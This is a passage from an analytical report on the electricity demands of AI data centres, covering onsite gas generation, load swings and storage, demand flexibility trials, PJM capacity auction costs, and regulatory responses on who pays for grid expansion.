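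The total is almost as large as the IEA's 2035 projection for all the world's data centres, another sign that developers are unlikely to build everything they have announced. The comparison with the grid is more useful because it implies that each onsite plant emits about 80% more than the grid power it replaces. The difference would shrink if developers added solar panels and batteries, or used their plants for only a few years.

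### How much could be running by 2030

The IEA projects that data centres worldwide will have 15 to 27 GW of onsite gas-fired capacity by 2030. After allowing for spare turbines, this would meet 9 to 20 GW of demand and cover 6% to 13% of the growth in US data centre capacity. At a load factor of 70%, the plants would produce about 55 to 123 TWh a year. The IEA expects gas to supply around 340 TWh to data centres in 2030, so most of their gas-fired electricity would still come from power plants on the grid.

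The lower end of the range already looks too low. Cleanview's October figures for plants operating or under construction add up to 20.7 GW in the United States alone. Some of these plants may be finished late, and owners may remove others once they have a grid connection, as xAI did with some of its turbines. But developers also have more than three years left to start and finish new ones.

BloombergNEF calculates that data centres will need 48 GW of onsite gas by 2035 if the US grid never connects more than 10 GW of new data centre demand in a year, its highest estimate so far. Developers had announced 124 GW at the time, but had given target dates for only 56% of it.

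A few very large projects could determine where in the IEA's range the total falls. In August 2026 Amazon confirmed that it had bought GW Ranch, a West Texas site with a permit for 35 turbines and 7.65 GW of capacity, according to Thomas (2026), in *Scoop*. It could become the largest gas-fired power plant ever built in the United States. If Amazon finished it by 2030, the plant would account for more than a quarter of the IEA's upper figure and about half of its lower one.

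With the IEA's allowance for spare turbines, the plant's 7.65 GW of capacity would reliably supply a data centre of only 4.5 to 5.9 GW. The permit allows 33 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, roughly what the plant would emit if every turbine ran all the time. With some turbines kept as spares and a load factor of 70%, it would emit about half as much.

Thomas reports that between June and October, Anthropic went from buying very little onsite gas power to being one of the largest buyers. A large gas-engine plant at Novva's data centre in West Jordan, Utah, has started operating with almost no media attention. A satellite image from August shows four finished blocks of gas engines there.

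## Load swings, batteries and flexible operation

An AI data centre's demand can change by tens of megawatts in less than a second, which is too fast for gas turbines and engines to follow on their own. Operators need batteries or special software to smooth these swings, whether the power is generated on site or comes from the grid. Some of the same tools could let a data centre use less grid power for a few hours when supply is tight, which might let it connect to the grid sooner. Measurements on real grids and training clusters confirm the fast swings. The evidence for cuts lasting hours is more limited, because it comes mainly from trials on groups of chips that use about as much power as one modern rack.

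### Why demand jumps

Developers train a large model by dividing the work among thousands of accelerators. Each accelerator uses its share of a batch of data to calculate how the model's parameters should change. The accelerators must then exchange their results before any of them can start the next batch. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) reports that accelerators run close to their rated power while they calculate and can drop close to idle during the exchange. On NVIDIA's H100, the drop is about 80% and takes milliseconds, according to *EasyRider* (2026).

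Most fluctuations in electricity demand cancel out because devices switch on and off at different times. If 100,000 chips each alternated at random between 200 and 1,000 watts, spending half their time at each level, their total demand would average 60 megawatts and typically stray from that by only about 0.13 megawatts. If they all switched together, total demand would swing between 20 and 100 megawatts.

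The IEA attributes these swings to both training and inference (the use of trained models), but the Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) states that inference does not create similar patterns. That is plausible, since users' requests arrive at different times and the chips that answer them don't all have to wait for one another. If so, the problem is concentrated at sites that run large training jobs.

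### From 6 to 30 megawatts in a quarter of a second

Spencer and colleagues cite an example from the engineering firm Elevate Energy Consulting, in which demand from a block of an AI training data centre rose from 6 to 30 megawatts in 0.25 seconds. This is a single example, but the speed is credible. According to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026), chips can change their power draw within microseconds, but their power supplies react more slowly, so a jump across a whole facility takes at least roughly 50 milliseconds, a fifth of the time in this example.

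A typical aeroderivative gas turbine needs about five minutes to reach full output after starting. It can then change its output by about half its capacity per minute. A 30-megawatt turbine would therefore take 96 seconds to add 24 megawatts, nearly 400 times as long as the data centre took. Matching the jump with turbines alone would require about 11.5 gigawatts of capacity.

The amount of energy involved is small. If the turbine's output rose steadily, the gap between supply and demand would average 12 megawatts over the 96 seconds:

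½ × 24 MW × 96 s ÷ 3,600 s per hour = 0.32 MWh

Four or five large electric car batteries could hold that much energy. Supplying the power is harder, because the storage has to deliver 24 megawatts almost instantly and may have to do so again a few seconds later.

### Effects on the grid

A jump of 24 megawatts is minor for a large grid because hundreds of generators share it. Repeated swings are more worrying because they can build up if they match a frequency at which the grid or its equipment naturally oscillates. Choukse and colleagues found that the swings in their measurements were concentrated between 0.2 and 3 hertz (Hz), or cycles per second. Regions joined by long power lines can resonate below 1 Hz, and neighbouring generators at about 1 to 2.5 Hz. The shafts of large turbines resonate from about 7 Hz upwards, and prolonged vibration can damage them.

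In January 2019 the output of an unstable power plant in Florida swung by about 200 megawatts, setting off an oscillation that stopped only when the plant went out of service. The event caused no serious disruption, but Choukse and colleagues warn that large training jobs could produce much bigger swings.

*Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* describes several oscillations that instruments have recorded at or near data centres:

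| Frequency | Place | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 Hz | Grid of Dominion, the main utility in Northern Virginia | Repeating cycle of computing work |
| 14.7 to 14.8 Hz | Dominion's grid | Input stage of backup power units |
| 49 and 71 Hz | A Meta data centre | Power supplies interacting with the site's electrical network |

At first the 0.40 Hz cycle looked like a fault in the grid. A meter that records 15-minute averages would not show it, because each reading would average 360 cycles. The oscillation near 15 Hz lasted about two hours, and the data centre's owner confirmed the cause. Only the slowest of the three oscillations came directly from the computing work, so smoothing that work would not remove the other two.

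Data centres can also disconnect suddenly. In Northern Virginia, demand fell by 1,500 megawatts in July 2024 and by 1,800 megawatts in February 2025. *Practical Guidance and Considerations for Large Load Interconnections* (Thomas, Quint and Baker, 2025) attributes these drops to protection systems inside the data centres that grid operators did not know about and nobody had coordinated. When the voltage dips, such systems can switch a site to backup power, and many sites may switch at once, leaving the grid with far more generation than it needs.

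These two events are better evidence of danger to the grid than the training swings, because each involved more than a gigawatt. Such events don't require AI, since conventional data centres can have the same protection systems.

Utilities have started to set limits on load swings. According to Choukse and colleagues, a utility may cap how many megawatts a site can add or drop per second, and how much of its load variation can fall within a sensitive frequency range, such as 0.1 to 20 Hz. The rules differ between utilities. In June 2026, California's grid operator, CAISO, published draft requirements in its *Large Load Technical Requirements Straw Proposal* (2026), after studying the effects of large loads, including AI training sites.

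### Rack power and direct current

The swings are growing partly because each rack uses more power. Spencer and colleagues compare three generations of NVIDIA equipment:

| Generation | Rated power per chip | Chips per rack | Power per rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere (2020) | 400 W | 32 | 13 kW |
| Blackwell | 1,000 W | 72 | 130 kW |
| Rubin (announced) | Not given | Not given | 600 kW |

The 2020 figure of 13 kilowatts is probably too low. Thirty-two chips at 400 watts use 12.8 kilowatts, which leaves only 0.2 kilowatts for the processors, storage and network equipment that the figure is meant to include. In the Blackwell rack, that other equipment uses 45% of the power. If the share was the same in 2020, the Ampere rack used about 23 kilowatts, and power per rack has grown less than sixfold since then, compared with the tenfold increase in the table. The planned rise to 600 kilowatts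 would still be very large.

A 600-kilowatt rack needs 1,500 amps at 400 volts of direct current, but only 750 amps at 800 volts. Halving the current cuts the heat lost in a given cable to a quarter. Alternatively, a designer can use a cable with a quarter of the copper, which has four times the resistance, and lose the same amount of heat as before.

The full saving isn't always possible, because a cable with a quarter of the copper has half the surface to shed the same heat, so it runs hotter. Where temperature sets the limit, the cable needs about 40% of the original copper. That is still a substantial saving in a building where the power equipment could take up as much space as the computers at lower voltages.

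A separate change is the shift from alternating to direct current. Chips and batteries both work with direct current, so converting the grid's supply once and distributing it as direct current removes some conversion steps. If each step loses 2%, four steps lose almost 8% of the power and two lose about 4%. However, faults are harder to interrupt with direct current. Alternating current repeatedly drops to zero, which helps a circuit breaker put out an electric arc. Direct current does not, so cutting it off requires fast electronics.

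### Storage from milliseconds to hours

No single kind of storage suits every swing. Operators combine several, and the times they cover overlap:

| Storage | Usual location | Time covered |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitors | Servers and racks | Milliseconds to seconds |
| Battery backup units | Racks | Seconds to minutes |
| Uninterruptible power supply (UPS) | Electrical rooms | Minutes, until generators start |
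| Large batteries | Separate units on the site | Minutes to hours |

A load swing that repeats at 0.40 Hz happens 12.6 million times a year. Lithium-ion batteries typically last for thousands of full cycles, and although shallow cycles do less damage, a battery that absorbed every swing could wear out quickly. Capacitors store electric charge directly, without the chemical reactions that wear out a battery. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) finds that supercapacitors, which hold more energy than ordinary capacitors, withstand very frequent cycling with little loss of performance. *EasyRider* describes a rack power supply that takes a change in power draw lasting milliseconds and spreads it over 30 seconds or more.

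Software can also smooth demand by giving chips unneeded calculations while they wait for data. Choukse and colleagues built a version called Firefly, which slowed training by less than 5%. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that a similar program completely removed the pulses caused by training on a very large cluster. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* presents the method as quick to deploy on existing machines and reports that the smoothing hardware in some newer NVIDIA racks lasts only one or two years.

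Filling the gaps in a chip's power use wastes electricity. If a chip uses 1,000 watts for 80% of the time and 200 watts for the rest, it averages 840 watts. Filling the gaps completely would raise the average to 1,000 watts, an increase of 19%. Filling them only to 600 watts would add almost 10%. The waste would improve a site's PUE, because the chips themselves use the extra power.

The IEA expects large onsite batteries at data centres to grow from about 5 GW in 2025 to between 20 and 25 GW in 2030. About half would be in the United States, where utilities and other companies would have connected more than 90 GW of batteries to the grid by then. UPS capacity would grow by more than 100 GW over the same period, but most of these systems hold only enough energy for a short outage.

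The projection for large batteries gives their power but not how long they can sustain it. Batteries totalling 25 GW would hold 100 GWh with four hours of storage, but only 25 GWh with one hour. Duration matters little for smoothing swings, but it determines whether a data centre could run on batteries through an evening of high demand. An operator that keeps its batteries full in case of a power cut can't empty them to help the grid.

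### Cutting grid demand on request

A data centre can take less power from the grid by using its own batteries or generators, cutting back on cooling, or doing less computing at the site. Using batteries or generators is the simplest choice because the computers keep running, but batteries run down, and permits may limit how long emergency generators can run.

Cooling offers much less at an efficient site. All overhead combined makes up less than 12% of the average hyperscale data centre's electricity use, and an operator could not switch off the cooling for long without overheating the chips. Overhead is a third of the total at the average colocation site, so there is more to cut.

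Operators can cut the power used for computing by pausing a training job and resuming it from a saved copy, giving a job fewer chips, or limiting the power each chip may use. They can also send requests to a data centre in another region, which helps only if the grid there has power to spare.

### How much room flexibility would make

Grid operators build for the highest demand of the year, which leaves much of the system idle the rest of the time. Suppose power plants can supply 100 GW, and demand exceeds 95 GW for only 60 hours a year. The existing plants could supply a new data centre load of 5 GW if it reduced its demand during those 60 hours.

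The IEA calculates that current electricity systems have enough room for all the data centres it expects to open by 2035, provided their demand is flexible for 0.1% to 1% of the hours in a year, or 9 to 88 hours.

*Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparable estimate that US grids could accommodate up to 100 GW of new data centres if they cut their use by about 25% for up to 200 hours a year. The paper describes this as "far less than 1% of the time", but 200 hours is 2.3% of a year. The smaller figure makes sense only as a share of energy, since a 25% cut for 200 hours reduces annual consumption by about 0.6%.

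The IEA's result is plausible for power plants but much less so for power lines. A country can have spare generating capacity while the substation next to a data centre cluster is full for thousands of hours a year. This is a serious limitation because about 60% of the world's data centre capacity is in clusters. The April study also doesn't specify how deep the cuts would have to be or how many would fall on consecutive days, which matters because a battery could cover 88 separate hours of high demand but not an 88-hour cold spell.

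The IEA's result for "current electricity systems" also assumes that today's spare capacity will still be available to data centres. By 2035, electric cars, heating and industry will use some of it, and old power plants will close. Data centres can have the room the IEA describes if utilities build enough to cover both the new demand and the closures. Running existing plants for more hours would also burn more fuel, so the result is of little use for estimating emissions.

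### Field trials

The best evidence that data centres can cut their computing on request comes from Emerald AI, which sells software for this purpose. It worked with NVIDIA, Oracle and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit whose DCFlex programme tests flexible data centres.

| Trial | Equipment | Result | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, May 2025 | 256 chips, about 100 kW | 25% less power | 3 hours |
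| London | 96 chips, 130 kW | About 30% less within 40 seconds | Emergency test |
| London | Same cluster | 10% to 40% less | 2 to 10 hours |
| Virginia and Chicago | Two clusters of 80 chips, 60 kW each | 10% of Virginia's requests moved to Chicago | 3 hours |

In Phoenix, Colangelo and colleagues divided jobs into four classes. The strictest allowed no loss of speed, and the most flexible allowed jobs to run up to 50% slower over three to six hours. Local utilities set the targets for two real periods of high demand, and the cluster met both. All 33 experiments met their targets without slowing any job beyond its limit. However, the researchers chose the mix of jobs and measured beforehand how each one responded to power limits, which a cloud company can't always do.

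The London trial was harder because the software didn't know when jobs would start or finish. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cluster met more than 200 power targets over five days, including some that came without warning. One test replayed the surge in demand when British viewers switched on their kettles at half-time in a football match. NVIDIA's *Blowing Off Steam* puts the real surge at about 1 GW. Offsetting it with 30% cuts would take 3.3 GW of AI data centres, about 26,000 times the size of the London cluster.

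In the Virginia trial, Williams and colleagues limited each chip to 375 watts and let software send excess requests to Chicago. Power use in Chicago rose by 3.1 kilowatts, about as much as an electric kettle uses. Answers from Virginia started about 30 milliseconds later on average, a delay few users would notice. A testing tool generated the requests, although Williams and colleagues refer to "live inference traffic".

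The trials show that the control software works, but not how far a gigawatt site could reduce its power use. The main obstacle may be the type of work. In all three trials, the clusters ran many small jobs or requests, so the software could slow or move some and protect others. A developer training a leading model may use most of a data centre for a single job. The developer could slow or pause that job, but would have no lower-priority work to slow or pause first.

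Utilities and technology companies have begun to move beyond trials. In August 2025 Google announced agreements with Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority to reduce its machine learning work when their grids are under strain. In September 2026 Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA launched an alliance to help flexible data centres connect faster (Parker, 2026, *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance*). It started with 18 members (Sivaram, 2026, *Data centers can be good citizens*).

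### Why operators hesitate

A data centre that shuts down loses far more revenue than it saves on electricity. A 1 GW data centre that shut down for 88 hours would save about $5 million at $60 per megawatt-hour. If it earned $10 billion to $12 billion a year, Cleanview's upper estimate, it would lose $100 million to $120 million in revenue. Electricity would have to cost more than $1,100 per megawatt-hour for the savings to exceed the lost revenue. Wholesale prices go that high in severe shortages, but rarely for long.

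Colocation companies may not know which of their tenants' computing jobs can wait. Colocation and service provider sites used 35% of data centre electricity in 2025. Their owners could still offer batteries, generators or changes in cooling, but would need tenants' cooperation to reduce computing.

Many operators also have service contracts with penalties for interruptions. Labels like those in the Phoenix trial could help by letting customers accept slower work for a lower price. Spencer and colleagues recommend such labels, and clear rules on when a grid operator can ask for cuts and how long the cuts can last.

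### Non-firm connections

With a firm connection, the grid operator plans to supply a customer's full demand even during the worst hours of the year. A non-firm connection allows the operator to reduce the supply under agreed conditions. Suppose a substation has 300 megawatts to spare during the busiest 1% of the year and 1,000 megawatts the rest of the time. A 1,000-megawatt data centre could connect now with 300 megawatts of firm supply and 700 megawatts of non-firm supply. For a fully firm connection, it might have to wait years for a new line.

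Opening earlier is a much better incentive than a payment for using less power. A site that lost 1% of its computing every year would take a century to lose as much as it gained by opening one year earlier. Companies that object to idle chips might therefore still accept occasional cuts, and those with enough batteries or generators might not have to stop any computing.

US regulators are making such connections easier to obtain. An order by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission in December 2025 led some grid operators to revise their terms for non-firm service, according to Williams and colleagues. In June 2026 the commission told all six regional operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for large customers, Power Magazine reported. But utilities and data centre companies were still looking for common operating guidelines that month (Trabish, 2026, *Data centers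 are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed*).

The guidelines have to cover what happens if a data centre fails to reduce its demand. A grid operator that has relied on a 700-megawatt cut would have to disconnect the site or cut off other customers. Disconnecting several large sites at once could cause the same kind of disturbance that Northern Virginia experienced in 2024 and 2025.

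## Effects on electricity prices and the policies proposed

Other customers may pay part of the cost of the power plants and lines that data centres need. New demand can lower prices for everyone on a grid with spare capacity, but it can raise them where capacity is short. The evidence from actual prices is mixed. Up to 2024, places with faster growth in electricity demand did not generally have larger price increases. But Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) attributes 46% of the cost of the last four capacity auctions in PJM, the largest US grid region, to data centres.

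### Prices and demand from 2019 to 2024

Household electricity prices rose faster than general inflation in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea between January 2019 and December 2025. Much of the increase followed the pandemic and the 2022 energy crisis, which raised fuel prices almost everywhere.

Spencer and colleagues compared changes in retail electricity prices, after inflation, with changes in electricity use between 2019 and 2024 in US states, EU countries, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. They found only a weak relationship. US states with faster growth in demand generally did not have larger price increases, which agrees with an earlier study by Wiser and colleagues (2025). In the European Union, prices often rose where demand was flat or falling.

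The European pattern shows why such a comparison can't settle the question. High prices make people use less electricity, so prices may have affected demand rather than demand affecting prices. The IEA acknowledges that it also didn't adjust for fuel costs, taxes, subsidies, network charges or price regulation. In a state with cheap gas and many new data centres, the low gas price could have hidden the data centres' effect on electricity prices.

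The IEA's price measure is also a problem because it averages what households and industry pay, weighted by how much each uses. Suppose households use 50 TWh at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour and industry uses 50 TWh at 8 cents, for an average of 11.5 cents. If industry uses another 20 TWh at 8 cents, the average falls to 10.9 cents, although nobody's price has changed. Data centres that buy at industrial rates could lower a state's average in the same way without saving households anything.

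The comparison covers all electricity demand, not only that of data centres, across whole states or countries, so a sharp price rise around one cluster of data centres may not show up. It also ends in 2024, before PJM's much higher capacity prices took effect in June 2025. It is good evidence that growing demand does not always raise prices, but it offers little evidence about what has happened in PJM since.

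### Spare capacity and new power plants

Paying for power plants and networks usually makes up 40% to 60% of the cost of an electricity system, and that cost barely changes with the amount of electricity sold. Suppose a system sells 100 TWh a year, with fixed costs of $5 billion and fuel and other running costs of $50 per megawatt-hour. Data centres then add 10 TWh:

| Case | Sales (TWh) | Fixed costs | Fixed cost per MWh | Total cost per MWh |
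|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data centres | 100 | $5 billion | $50 | $100 |
| Data centres use spare capacity | 110 | $5 billion | $45 | $95 |
| Data centres need new plants and lines | 110 | $6 billion | $55 | $105 |

The price rises if the new equipment costs more than $500 million a year, which is what the extra 10 TWh brings in at the old average of $50 per MWh. The equipment is more likely to cost more than that when turbines and transformers are scarce. The same data centres can lower the price while they use spare capacity, then raise it when that capacity runs out.

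Extra demand can raise wholesale electricity prices well before anyone builds anything, because the most expensive plant needed at a given moment usually sets the price for all of them. For example, if existing customers use 100 million megawatt-hours a year and extra demand brings in a plant that raises the price from $40 to $42 per megawatt-hour, those customers pay $200 million more a year. Most of that money goes to the owners of cheaper plants, whose costs have not changed. Buyers with long-term fixed-price contracts avoid the increase until their contracts end.

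### Load factor and capacity utilisation

Data centres run day and night, so their average demand is about 75% to 90% of their peak. This high load factor spreads the cost of the grid over more electricity. But operators often use much less capacity than they contract for.

Suppose a grid company spends $100 a year for every kilowatt of capacity that a customer contracts. The customers below all have the same peak demand of 600 megawatts:

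| Customer | Contracted (MW) | Average demand (MW) | Load factor | Capacity utilisation | Grid cost per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group of ordinary customers | 600 | 360 | 60% | 60% | $19 |
| Data centre with a contract that fits | 600 | 480 | 80% | 80% | $14 |
| Data centre that contracts too much | 1,000 | 480 | 80% | 48% | $24 |

The data centre's steady demand cuts the grid cost per megawatt-hour by a quarter, but its oversized contract more than cancels the saving. If the data centre paid the same $19 per megawatt-hour as ordinary customers, it would contribute $80 million towards a grid cost of $100 million, and other customers would have to cover the remaining $20 million. The 400 megawatts it never uses could also have served other customers.

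The example may make the oversized data centre look better than it would in practice, since large customers in Texas drew at most 43% of their approved capacity. Steady demand also has a drawback. A data centre that runs at nearly full power all year is still doing so in the hour when the whole system is closest to its limit, so it adds almost its entire load to the peak that grid operators have to plan for.

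### The PJM auctions

PJM serves more than 67 million people in all or parts of 13 states and the District of Columbia, including Northern Virginia. It runs a capacity market, an auction that pays power plants to be available in a future year, on top of what they earn from selling electricity. PJM uses a forecast of peak demand to decide how much capacity it needs, so a data centre can affect the price years before it opens.

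The prices below come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026), and the data centre figures from Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets. Each year runs from June to May.

| Year of supply | Price per MW per day | Value of auction | Data centres in peak forecast (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | Not given |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | 7,927 |
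| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | 11,993 |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | 17,071 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | 21,470 |

A plant with 100 megawatts of reliable capacity earned about $1.1 million a year from this market at the 2024/25 price and will earn $11.9 million at the latest price. The last three auctions ended at a price cap that PJM agreed with the states' governors and federal regulators.

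The latest auction, whose results came out on 14 July 2026, did not attract enough capacity even at the maximum price. PJM (2026) reported a shortfall of 6,831 megawatts against its reliability standard. It will have a reserve of 14.7% above forecast peak demand, compared with a target of 20%. PJM says this raises the risk of shortages but does not necessarily mean it will be unable to meet demand.

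New plants and upgrades to existing ones provided only 525 megawatts, less than 0.4% of the capacity PJM bought, even though high prices should encourage developers to build. One reason is that PJM held the auction about 23 months before the supply year, while a new gas turbine takes about five years to arrive. The auction also guarantees a price for only one year. In the short term, therefore, most of the extra money goes to existing plants. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) cites PJM's conclusion in May that its current market design could not secure adequate supply.

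Without the cap, the price would have been $554.72 in most of the region, and the auction would have cost another $13.3 billion and secured only 77 megawatts more, according to PJM's simulation. The simulation may overstate how good a bargain the cap was for customers, because it used the offers that companies made under the cap, and some owners of expensive plants may not have bothered to make one. A low cap could also discourage construction in later years.

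### How much of the cost data centres caused

Monitoring Analytics attributes $6.3 billion, or 38%, of the latest auction's cost to data centres. Over the last four auctions, it attributes $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion total to them. These totals overstate what customers pay directly, because utilities that own plants or have long-term contracts are not fully exposed to the auction price.

Most of the cost relates to data centres that hadn't been built when the auctions took place. In the December 2025 auction, they accounted for $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion that the monitor attributed to data centres, Utility Dive reported. Data centres also made up nearly 5,100 megawatts of the 5,250-megawatt increase in PJM's peak forecast since the previous auction (PJM, 2025).

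The monitor estimated how much less the auctions would have cost without data centres if everything else had stayed the same. Other causes could still explain more than the remaining 54%. For example, if a price rises only when demand grows and new supply is delayed at the same time, removing either cause would prevent the whole increase, so an analyst could attribute 100% of it to each.

Data centres pushed up demand in a market that was already poor at adding supply. Power plants waited in long connection queues, and supply tightened further when PJM changed its rules so that some gas plants counted for less capacity than before. Monitoring Analytics itself criticised PJM for introducing the new design without testing it fully. In *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) of SemiAnalysis mainly blame PJM's auction design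 and modelling. They estimate that errors in PJM's model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They based this figure on their own reconstruction of the model, and they sell access to that reconstruction, but the figure is compatible with the monitor's estimate.

Data centres have a smaller effect on the total cost of electricity than on the capacity auctions. In the first half of 2026, wholesale power in PJM cost $114.50 per megawatt-hour, and the monitor calculates that it would have cost $103.40 without data centres' effect on capacity prices. The difference is about 10% of the total cost, or about $10 a month for a household using 900 kilowatt-hours a month if its supplier passes on the full amount. *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* (Howland, 2026) gives a similar share for a slightly longer period.

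Wholesale costs rose by $38 per megawatt-hour between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Electricity itself accounted for $23 of this and capacity for $13. January had by far the highest monthly average, at $191 per megawatt-hour. The monitor's president, Joseph Bowring, told Utility Dive that data centres had also raised energy and transmission costs. The $11 estimate leaves those effects out, so it may understate data centres' total effect on bills.

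Some of the demand behind these prices may never appear. After utilities lowered their forecasts for large customers, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies calculated that PJM might need to buy only 630 megawatts of emergency capacity instead of about 6,800 (Howland, 2026, *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). In November the market monitor and several states' official consumer advocates asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it had removed data centres from the forecast, warning of billions of dollars in unnecessary costs (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

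A small correction to the forecast would not necessarily lower the price. PJM's July auction was so short of capacity that removing 1 GW of speculative projects would still have left a shortage and kept the price at the cap. Removing all 21 GW of data centres would have produced a surplus.

### Flat forward prices in Texas

Texas has even more proposed data centres than PJM, but traders there did not expect a lasting rise in prices. On 5 March 2026, the forward price of electricity in northern Texas, which is the price agreed in advance for later delivery, was roughly flat through 2030 apart from large seasonal swings. ERCOT has no capacity market, so power plants depend on electricity prices to recover their costs. An expected shortage should therefore affect forward prices more clearly than it would in a region with separate capacity payments.

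The flat prices suggest that traders expected supply to keep pace with demand. Data centres may still be pushing prices up, because prices might otherwise have been falling. Traders may also have assumed that most of the projects in the Texas queue would never open. Gas prices also matter because they often determine the price of electricity.

Forward prices are less reliable for distant years, because few contracts for those years are traded and buyers may pay extra for certainty. The figures also date from a period when the connection queue was nearly doubling. They cover electricity at a trading hub and exclude the cost of new power lines, which customers pay for separately. Even so, Texas was adding solar, wind and battery capacity rapidly, while PJM's auctions attracted very little new supply. The contrast suggests that how fast a region can add power plants matters as much as how many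 data centres it attracts.

### Who pays for the grid

Most grid companies recover their costs through regulated charges on every customer's bill. Some charges depend on how much electricity a customer uses and others on capacity. A new customer usually also pays to connect, and the rules for that payment can shift large sums between new and existing customers.

A shallow connection charge covers only the equipment that links the customer to the grid, while a deep charge also covers reinforcements that the customer makes necessary elsewhere on the grid. A data centre that needs a $20 million link and $200 million of reinforcements would pay $20 million under shallow charging and $220 million under deep charging.

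Under shallow charging, the data centre also pays network charges every month, so other customers don't necessarily bear the $200 million. If it stays for decades and uses the capacity it asked for, it may repay the whole sum. The risk is that it closes early or never uses all of that capacity. Deep charging removes most of that risk but can be unfair to whoever connects first, since later customers may use lines that the first one paid for.

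Ireland and Singapore charge data centres only for the direct connection, according to Spencer and colleagues. PJM and California add the cost of applicable grid upgrades, and Germany may require a contribution based on capacity. Most countries apply the same tariffs to data centres as to other large customers.

US utilities have gone furthest in writing special terms:

- A **minimum bill** makes the customer pay for a set share of its contracted capacity even if it uses less.
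- An **exit fee** covers some of the remaining costs if the customer closes or leaves early.
- **Collateral** gives the utility money to fall back on if the data centre never opens.

The oversized data centre in the earlier example contracted for 1,000 megawatts. If it reached only 200 megawatts in its first year and paid $100 per kilowatt of actual peak demand, it would contribute $20 million towards a $100 million cost. A minimum bill set at 80% of its contracted capacity would raise that to $80 million and give the company a good reason to ask for less capacity.

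By April 2026, regulators or utilities in 24 states had approved or proposed some combination of these terms, with minimum bills lasting up to 20 years. In January 2027, Virginia will introduce a separate rate class for customers above 25 megawatts with load factors over 75%. These customers will face minimum charges, exit fees and long commitments. The load factor threshold is at the bottom of the IEA's range for data centres, so nearly all large ones should fall into this class.

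Hydro-Québec, Quebec's public utility, proposed charging data centres above 5 megawatts about twice what large customers now pay. Minimum bills and exit fees protect other customers if a data centre uses less electricity than it promised, but the doubled rate would apply even if it used as much as promised. The rate could bring in more than the data centre costs the system, in which case data centres would subsidise other customers.

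Spencer and colleagues think the new terms protect utilities more clearly than they protect households. Few US states legally require data centres to cover their full costs. Legislators in Georgia considered a ban on passing data centres' electricity investment costs to other customers, but chose more flexible protections instead. Terms that apply only to new contracts also don't cover equipment that utilities have already bought.

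On 4 March 2026 Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from electricity price increases caused by their data centres. They could do this by, for example, paying for grid upgrades or securing additional power plants. The pledge is not legally binding.

Bowring argues that the companies cannot keep the pledge under PJM's current rules, and simple arithmetic supports him. If existing customers need 100 GW of capacity at $100 per megawatt per day, and data centres add 10 GW and push the price to $300, the data centres pay the full $1.1 billion a year for their own capacity. But the existing customers' annual cost rises from $3.7 billion to $11 billion, and connection charges and minimum bills do not reimburse them for the increase.

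Data centres can also shift costs to other customers when they avoid the grid. If a data centre buys the output of an existing plant next door, other customers lose that supply. If it generates its own power but keeps a grid connection as a backup, it may pay little towards the lines it still relies on.

### What regulators have done since April 2026

US regulators have started several reforms since the IEA's study, but at the end of October PJM still had no final arrangement for charging data centres for new capacity.

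| Date in 2026 | Decision or proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | Federal regulators tell six grid operators to justify or change their rules for large customers | Replies due by mid-November |
| 29 September | They rule on PJM's plan to buy emergency capacity | Accepted in part, suspended for five months |
| 9 October | They rule on PJM's plan to limit supply to large customers without matching new generation | Mostly rejected |
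| 29 October | PJM submits a revised plan for emergency capacity | Purchase planned for March 2027 |

The June orders from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) cover customers that need more than 50 megawatts and connect at over 69 kilovolts, according to *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (Wilson and Li, 2026). Grid operators must address five issues, including preventing cost shifts and making transmission costs transparent, and FERC later gave them until mid-November to respond (Howland, 2026). Latitude Media's *FERC to grid operators connect large loads to transmission faster* notes that the changes will not disrupt deals already under negotiation. That avoids uncertainty for developers but leaves any unfair terms in those deals in place.

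FERC regulates wholesale markets and transmission between states, while the states regulate retail sales, according to the law firm White & Case. FERC can stop a grid operator from charging the wrong utility, but a state decides how that utility divides the cost between data centres and households.

Power Magazine reported that FERC had earlier found PJM's rules for data centres next to power plants "unjust and unreasonable" and ordered three new kinds of transmission service, including options for sites willing to limit how much power they take from the grid. PJM also had to change its rules on onsite generation to reduce cost shifting.

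PJM's emergency purchase, which it calls a backstop, is its most direct attempt to make data centres pay for new supply. PJM would sign contracts of up to 15 years at an average of no more than $555 per megawatt per day. According to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026), utilities and other suppliers would share the cost based on the growth of large customers between summer 2026 and 2028/29. The longer contracts should make new plants easier to finance than the normal one-year price does.

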